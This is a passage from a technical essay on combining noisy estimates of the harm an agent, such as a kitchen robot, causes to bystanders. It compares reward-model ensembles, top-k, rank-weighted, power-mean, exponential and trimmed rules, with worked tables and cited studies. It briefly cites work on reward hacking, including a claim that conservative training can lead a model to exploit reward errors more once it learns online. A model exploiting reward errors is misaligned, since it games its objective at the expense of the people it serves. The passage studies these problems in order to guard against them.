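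The five reward models also all estimate the same preference, so taking their minimum corresponds to the worst-case rule of Alamdari and colleagues, not their worst-off rule, which compares people with different interests. Taking the minimum discards the evidence from four of the models, but doing the same across five people would ignore four people's losses. The results support caution about uncertain estimates, but they do not show that a maximin penalty across bystanders is better than a sum.

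Later work clarifies when the minimum is justified. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three of Coste's methods from one formula, in which an imagined adversary can distort the distribution of rewards but is penalized for doing so. The formula gives the mean when distortion is penalized very heavily and the minimum when it isn't penalized at all, so the minimum suits a designer who thinks the reward model could be wrong in any direction. The variance penalty lies between these and is exact for normally distributed errors, but it can lower scores too much. If eight of ten models score an answer at 10 and two score it at 2, a strong variance penalty can push the combined score below 2, the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the minimum can do worse than the mean if the models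 are few or make correlated errors.

Correlated errors limit all of these methods. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each model's error into a shared part and an individual part, as in the case of bystanders with correlated errors. The shared part does not show up as disagreement between the models, and the paper proves that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal it without further assumptions. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error only to 0.77σ, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.71σ. Taking the minimum doesn't remove the shared part either, and a margin based on disagreement will be too narrow.

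More caution is not always safer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimistic selection improves on picking the highest score, but only in a deliberately simplified model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that very conservative training on fixed data can make a model exploit reward errors more once it starts learning online. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the worst-case reward with the worst-case regret, much as the minimax-regret rules for treatment choice do. Ensembles also need more computing resources to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

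To detect an error shared by all its models, the agent needs a measurement from outside them. A robot could compare its predictions with the time people actually take to cook. But Afrin and Shihab show that random error in such a measurement looks exactly like a shared error, because it shifts every comparison equally. They remedy this by using two outside measurements with independent errors and counting only the part of the apparent error that appears in both comparisons.

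### Whom to observe next

A margin makes the agent act cautiously on the data it has. Collecting more data shrinks the margin, but how much this helps depends on whose loss the agent observes and on the rule that combines the losses.

Cousins gives the example of estimating the welfare of the worse-off of two groups, whose expected utilities are 1 and 10. Once the estimate for the better-off group is accurate to within 9, improving it further does not help, so nearly all the effort should go to the worse-off group. If the aim is to estimate the average instead, a one-unit error matters equally in either group.

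Cousins also derived an approximate value for one more observation, using the power means described earlier, where p = 1 gives the average and a very large p gives the maximum. Let hᵢ be the margin for bystander i, wᵢ the person's weight, mᵢ the number of observations so far and uᵢ the upper bound on the loss. Let U be the power mean of all the upper bounds. One more observation of bystander i lowers U by about

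(hᵢ × wᵢ) / (2mᵢ) × (uᵢ / U)^(p − 1).

The first part arises because margins shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so one more observation removes about 1/(2m) of the margin. For the average, the second part equals 1, so the size of a person's loss does not affect the value of observing that person. For larger p, observing people with high upper bounds matters more. If two flatmates have upper bounds of 10 and 1 minutes but are otherwise alike, observing the first is worth ten times as much as observing the second at p = 2, and a billion times as much at p = 10.

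A maximin penalty therefore requires precise estimates for the people with the highest upper bounds, while a summed penalty requires them for everyone. An upper bound may be high only because the agent knows little about that person's loss. Suppose the estimates in the kitchen happen to equal the true losses. The unharmed visitor then has an upper bound of 10 minutes and the flatmates have upper bounds of 4, so under either penalty the robot has a reason to watch the visitor first. With about six times as many observations, the visitor's bound falls to 4, and a robot with a maximin penalty gains little by continuing. If all observations are equally noisy and take equal effort, a robot with a summed penalty should continue until the visitor's error is as small as everyone else's, which takes 25 times the original number of observations.

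Cousins acknowledges that this calculation is a heuristic, because it assumes the current estimates are roughly right. A designer who must plan data collection in advance cannot use it. In *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this case for medical trials used to decide, separately for each group, whether to adopt a treatment. They looked for the number of participants from each group that minimizes the largest expected regret.

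If the aim is average welfare and the groups' outcomes are equally noisy, each group's share of the trial should be proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 2/3. A minority that makes up 20% of the population should supply about 28% of the participants. The minority gets more than its population share because an additional observation reduces uncertainty more in a small sample. If the aim is to limit the regret of whichever group has the most, each group should supply half the participants. Sampling in proportion to population was optimal when researchers had to make a single decision for everybody from the pooled data.

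Before collecting any data, the designer has to allow for a large loss in any group, so equal samples make sense. Once the first results are in, the robot can follow Cousins's advice to concentrate on the worst-off by no longer observing people whose losses are clearly too small to affect the maximum.

### What one answer per person can reveal

An agent that learns from people's choices is also limited because some rules need information that simple choices do not contain. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) asked which rules a planner can apply if each person answers only one question of the form "Do you prefer A or B?" They assumed that options have known features and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features.

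Under these assumptions, one answer per person is enough to find the option with the highest total welfare. Each answer gives a little information about the direction of that person's preferences, and averaging over many people and random questions recovers the average person's weights, which are all that is needed to rank options by total welfare.

One answer per person is not enough for a rule that takes inequality into account. For example, half of the residents of one building might want high shelves, half might want low ones, and nobody might care about the lighting. In a second building, half might want bright light, half dim light, and nobody might care about the shelves. Any question that involves both features splits the residents equally in both buildings, so the answers look the same. Yet moving the shelves would harm half of the residents in the first building and nobody in the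 second. The total effect is zero in both buildings, so the sum can be calculated without distinguishing them.

Asking each person for two answers solves the problem, because the planner can see which answers people give together. Ge and colleagues proved that, with enough people, two comparisons from each person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. One graded answer from each person, which reports whether they prefer an option strongly, also reveals it for almost any threshold of what counts as strong.

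Knowing the whole distribution in principle allows any rule to be applied, but it can require data on many more people. Four times as many people are enough to halve the guaranteed error for total welfare, compared with 16 times as many for a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average welfare. These figures are upper limits, and Ge and colleagues give none for a maximin rule.

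The result for sums also depends on strong assumptions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that without the link between features and utilities, comparisons generally cannot identify even the option with the highest total welfare. If a change would save two flatmates one minute each but make a third lose ten, two of the three would favor it, although the group would lose eight minutes in total. The votes would be the same if the third flatmate lost only half a minute, but the change would then save the group a minute and a half.

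Ge and colleagues avoid this problem partly by giving everyone's preferences the same overall strength. That assumption is questionable for harm to bystanders, since some people may be badly affected by changes that others barely notice. Observing more than people's choices can help. Halpern and colleagues mention that how long people take to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. A robot that times its flatmates in the kitchen has a more direct measure, because it observes how long each person is delayed and not only which arrangement they prefer.

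## Rules between the sum and the maximum

A designer can also choose from four common families of rules that give large losses extra weight without letting a single estimate determine the penalty. In the table, X₍₁₎ is the largest of n loss estimates, X₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. Each formula gives L when everybody's estimated loss is L, so multiplying it by n puts it on the scale of the summed penalty.

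| Family | Formula | Average (the sum divided by n) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k average | (X₍₁₎ + … + X₍ₖ₎) / k | k = n | k = 1 |
| Rank-weighted sum, or generalized Gini | w₁X₍₁₎ + … + wₙX₍ₙ₎, with weights that never increase and add up to 1 | every weight is 1/n | w₁ = 1 |
| Power mean | ((X₁ᵖ + … + Xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) | p = 1 | p grows without limit |
| Exponential rule | (1/t) × ln((e^(tX₁) + … + e^(tXₙ)) / n) | t approaches 0 | t grows without limit |

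Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, recommend the top-k average when a few outlier groups would otherwise dominate training. They point out that this average is a rank-weighted sum in which the first k weights are 1/k and the rest are zero.

Rank-weighted sums are now common in reinforcement learning with several affected parties. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses one because a plain sum can leave some people much worse off, while a maximin rule often gives poor results overall. If the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, shifting some loss from a worse-off person to a better-off one always lowers the penalty, as long as the shift is smaller than the gap between them. A top-k average lacks this property. For example, the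 top-three average is 3 minutes whether one flatmate loses 9 minutes and the rest lose nothing, or three flatmates lose 3 minutes each.

Power means depend on the ratios between losses and need estimates of zero or more, so the agent has to count apparent gains as zero. The exponential rule depends on the differences between losses and allows negative estimates. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for machine learning. The rule must be applied to several losses together, because with a single loss the logarithm cancels the exponential. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) notes that the usual formula therefore loses its benefits when a model learns from one example at a time.

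*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) interprets several of these rules as a game in which an adversary sees everyone's losses and chooses how much weight each person gets in an average. If the adversary can choose any weights, the result is the maximum. If the weights must be equal, it is the average. If the adversary has a fixed list of weights but can choose who gets each one, the result is a rank-weighted sum.

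Limiting the adversary also limits the effect of one bad estimate. Suppose one of ten estimates is 10 minutes too high and the rest are correct. The error adds 1 minute to the average, at most 3.3 minutes to the top-three average, and up to 10 minutes to the maximum. Cousins proved that for p of 1 or more, errors change a power mean by no more than the power mean of the errors' sizes, which here is 3.2 minutes for p = 2. The exponential rule doesn't provide this protection because it can give nearly all the weight to one person.

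### What ordinary noise does to each rule

When ten bystanders have equal losses and independent normal errors, the three largest errors have expected values of 1.54σ, 1.00σ and 0.66σ. The average of the three highest estimates is therefore too high by an expected 1.07σ, compared with 1.54σ for the maximum and zero for the average of all ten.

The next table uses the kitchen where ten people each lose 3 minutes and σ is 2 minutes. The last column gives each rule's penalty when one person loses 12 minutes, the other nine still lose 3, and all estimates are exact, to show how the rule responds to real harm.

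| Rule | Average penalty with noise (correct: 3) | Standard deviation | Exact penalty if one person loses 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Rank weights in proportion to 10, 9, …, 1 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Top-five average | 4.5 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Top-three average | 5.1 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Half the average plus half the maximum | 4.5 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Maximum | 6.1 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
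| Exponential rule, t = 0.25 per minute | 3.4 | 0.7 | 5.5 |

The top-three average has less bias than the maximum, but it loses even more of the response to real harm. Noise adds 2.1 minutes to it and the harmed person adds 3. For the exponential rule, these figures are 0.4 and 2.5. A top-k average selects people by rank alone, so a tiny error can change whose estimate counts. The exponential rule gives nearly equal weight to estimates that differ by much less than 1/t, which is 4 minutes here, so small errors have little effect.

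In a large group, the bias of the exponential rule has a simple formula. Suppose everyone truly loses L:

1. Each term e^(tXᵢ) equals e^(tL) × e^(teᵢ), where eᵢ is the error.
2. For normal errors, e^(teᵢ) averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average over many people is close to e^(tL + t²σ²/2).
3. Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives L + tσ²/2.

The bias is therefore tσ²/2, so the same noise causes more bias as the designer's concern for the worst-off grows. If σ is 2 minutes, the bias is half a minute at t = 0.25, one minute at t = 0.5 and two minutes at t = 1. The formula also holds when true losses differ, if the errors are unrelated to them and no single person dominates the total. It overstates the bias in small groups and fails once tσ approaches √(2 ln n), because the exponential rule cannot exceed the maximum.

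If the agent knows its error sizes, it can subtract tσᵢ²/2 from each person's estimate before applying the rule. At t = 0.25, this removes 0.1 minutes from the estimate for a flatmate with an error size of 1, and 3.1 minutes from the estimate for a visitor with an error size of 5. The average of the exponentials is then unbiased, although its logarithm is still slightly too low. The correction requires the errors to be normally distributed. No such correction exists for heavy-tailed errors, because their exponentials have an infinite average.

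The bias of a power mean depends on the size of the losses. If everybody in a large group loses the same amount L, and L is well above σ, the bias is about (p − 1)σ²/(2L). For p = 2 and σ = 2 minutes, that is roughly 0.7 minutes if everybody loses 3 minutes and 0.07 minutes if everybody loses 30. A power mean is therefore least reliable for actions that do little harm. If nobody is harmed and the agent sets negative estimates to zero, the power mean with p = 2 approaches 0.71σ as the group grows.

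How much a top-k average overestimates harm depends on whether k is a fixed number or a fixed share of the group. With 100 equally harmed bystanders, the top-three average is 2.2σ too high, close to the maximum's 2.5σ. An average of the top 30% is never more than 1.16σ too high, however many people there are.

### Picking settings by the three worst groups

*Stylized Meta-Album* compared a top-three measure with a measure based on the worst group alone. Each of its 12 datasets contains photographs of 20 kinds of subject redrawn in 20 visual styles, such as cloud or Chinese art, which gives 400 groups. Each test used K subjects and K styles, with one style dominant for each subject in the training data, so that a model might learn to recognize the style instead of the subject.

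Noise alone lowers the worst group's measured accuracy as K rises. A larger K also makes it more likely that some group really is hard to classify or has poor data. On small datasets, the worst group's accuracy fell to nearly zero for many training settings, so the program searching for good settings had almost no basis for choosing among them.

The researchers therefore selected settings by average accuracy on the three worst groups, but still judged the final models by accuracy on the single worst group. Their training method took equal numbers of examples from every group. The table gives the worst group's final accuracy with 64 groups, averaged over 50 runs.

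| Dataset | Settings chosen by overall accuracy | By the worst group | By the three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

The top-three measure did best on five of the six datasets, though only its gains over the worst-group measure for birds and plants were large compared with the standard errors. Overall accuracy also beat the worst-group measure on four datasets, even though the aim was to help the worst group. With 16 groups, the top-three measure beat the worst-group measure on only three datasets.

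The top-three average probably improves results mainly because it varies less by chance and uses information from more groups. Its lower bias probably matters less. With 64 equally accurate groups, the average would still be off by about 2.0σ, compared with 2.3σ for the worst group, and a bias shared by all settings doesn't change their ranking.

### Discarding the most extreme estimates

None of the four families protects fully against a huge error, but trimming does, because it discards the most extreme estimates before combining the rest. Training that concentrates on the examples a model handles worst is often unstable, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) suspected that mislabeled or otherwise unusual examples were a cause. In *DORO*, they developed a trimmed version of this training.

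Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Worst-case methods, which train on the examples the model handles worst, gave lower and more erratic accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, the worst-case methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but made the worst-case methods much worse again.

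At every training step, DORO discards the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. The user has to choose ε, which should be at least the true fraction of bad examples. But an example can have a high loss without being bad, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed good examples and kept bad ones when they cleaned COMPAS.

If a penalty for harm discards an estimate, that estimate may be the one for the only person who is badly harmed. Estimates for people with unusual needs are especially likely to be discarded, because their true losses look like estimation errors.

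Later work continues to combine trimming with extra weight on large losses. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, added a filter for poorly fitting observations to a smooth rule milder than a strict worst-case rule. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) trims the largest losses, then gives more weight to the largest that remain.

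In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to find a solution close to the one its theory describes. They treat bad training data and worst-case planning as separate problems, using robust averages to limit the influence of bad data while still planning for a shift in conditions. For a class of models that includes logistic regression, they prove that the remaining error grows at most in proportion to the square root of the share of corrupted data.

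A similar separation would suit a penalty for harm. The robot can trim outliers from its repeated observations of each person, then combine everyone's losses without dropping anyone. If it records delays of 5, 6, 5, 180 and 4 minutes for a visitor, the mean is 40 minutes but the median is 5. The exponential rule can also limit outliers, because a negative t reduces the influence of large values. With t = −0.25, it gives 5.8 minutes for the same observations, and the robot can then use a positive t across people. Neither method helps if the robot has observed the visitor only once or makes the same mistake every time.

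### Five bystanders under every rule

Suppose an action makes flatmate A lose 10 minutes and flatmates B, C, D and E lose 2 minutes each. The robot's estimates are correct except that it records a loss of 18 minutes for E. The table shows each rule's penalty with the correct losses and with this error.

| Rule | Correct losses: 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | With the error: 10, 2, 2, 2, 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 34 |
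| Average | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Top-three average | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Top-two average | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Rank weights in proportion to 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Exponential rule, t = 0.25 | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| Maximum | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Drop the highest, then average | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Drop the highest, then average the top two | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Drop the highest, then take the maximum | 2.0 | 10.0 |
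| Median | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The rules between the average and the maximum reduce the effect of many small errors, but they do not filter out a single large error like this one. It raises the maximum by 80% and the average by 89%, but it raises the top-two average and the exponential rule by more than 130%.

Suppose the robot could instead choose an action that makes each person lose 5 minutes. With correct estimates, the sum, the average, the top-three average and the power mean favor the action that harms A. With the error, all four favor the alternative, because the action that harms A seems to badly harm E as well.

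Dropping the highest estimate and then taking the maximum gives the correct penalty of 10 when E's loss is misrecorded. When every estimate is correct, the same rule drops A's loss, gives a penalty of 2 and picks the action that harms A. The median leaves out A's loss in both cases.

### Choosing how many people to count

A designer who cares only about the largest true loss can still use a top-k average as an estimate of it. Averaging several people lowers the figure, which can offset the upward bias from noise. Suppose true losses vary among bystanders with standard deviation s, and that both losses and errors are normal. If Tₖ is the average of the k largest of n standard normal draws, the two effects cancel on average when

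√(s² + σ²) × Tₖ = s × c(n).

For ten people with losses averaging 3 minutes, and with s and σ both 2 minutes, the largest true loss averages 6.1 minutes. The largest estimate averages 7.4 minutes and the mean of the three largest estimates averages 6.0, so k = 3 is a good choice. The table gives the k that comes closest to the largest true loss in other cases.

| Spread of true losses, s | k for 10 bystanders | k for 100 bystanders |
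|---|---|---|
| Half the error size | 5 | 31 |
| Equal to the error size | 3 | 9 |
| Twice the error size | 2 | 3 |

The designer can learn s from many past estimates, as empirical Bayes does. But the match holds only on average over many actions. If one person loses an hour and nobody else loses anything, the top-three average is 20 minutes even with perfect estimates.

For the exponential rule, a designer who accepts a bias of at most b can set t as high as 2b/σ². If σ is 2 minutes and b is half a minute, that limit is 0.25. With four times as many observations, it rises to 1.

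The value of t also determines how much weight one person's loss gets relative to another's. If one person loses d minutes more than another, an additional minute lost by that person counts e^(td) times as much as one lost by the other. For a gap of 10 minutes, this factor is about 12 at t = 0.25 and about 22,000 at t = 1. We can use the error size to calculate the bias at each value of t, but not to decide whether the factor ought to be 1, 12 or 22,000.

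It therefore helps to ask which rule the designer would use if every estimate were perfect. If the answer is the maximum, the designer is averaging over three people only to offset noise, and should reduce k as the estimates improve. But a designer who thinks that three serious losses are worse than one has a moral reason to count three people that doesn't depend on how accurate the estimates are.

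A rule based on a share of the group also depends on who counts as a bystander. If one of ten people loses an hour and the others lose nothing, the average of the largest 30% of losses is 20 minutes. Counting 90 unaffected neighbors as well reduces that average to 2 minutes, although the harm is the same.
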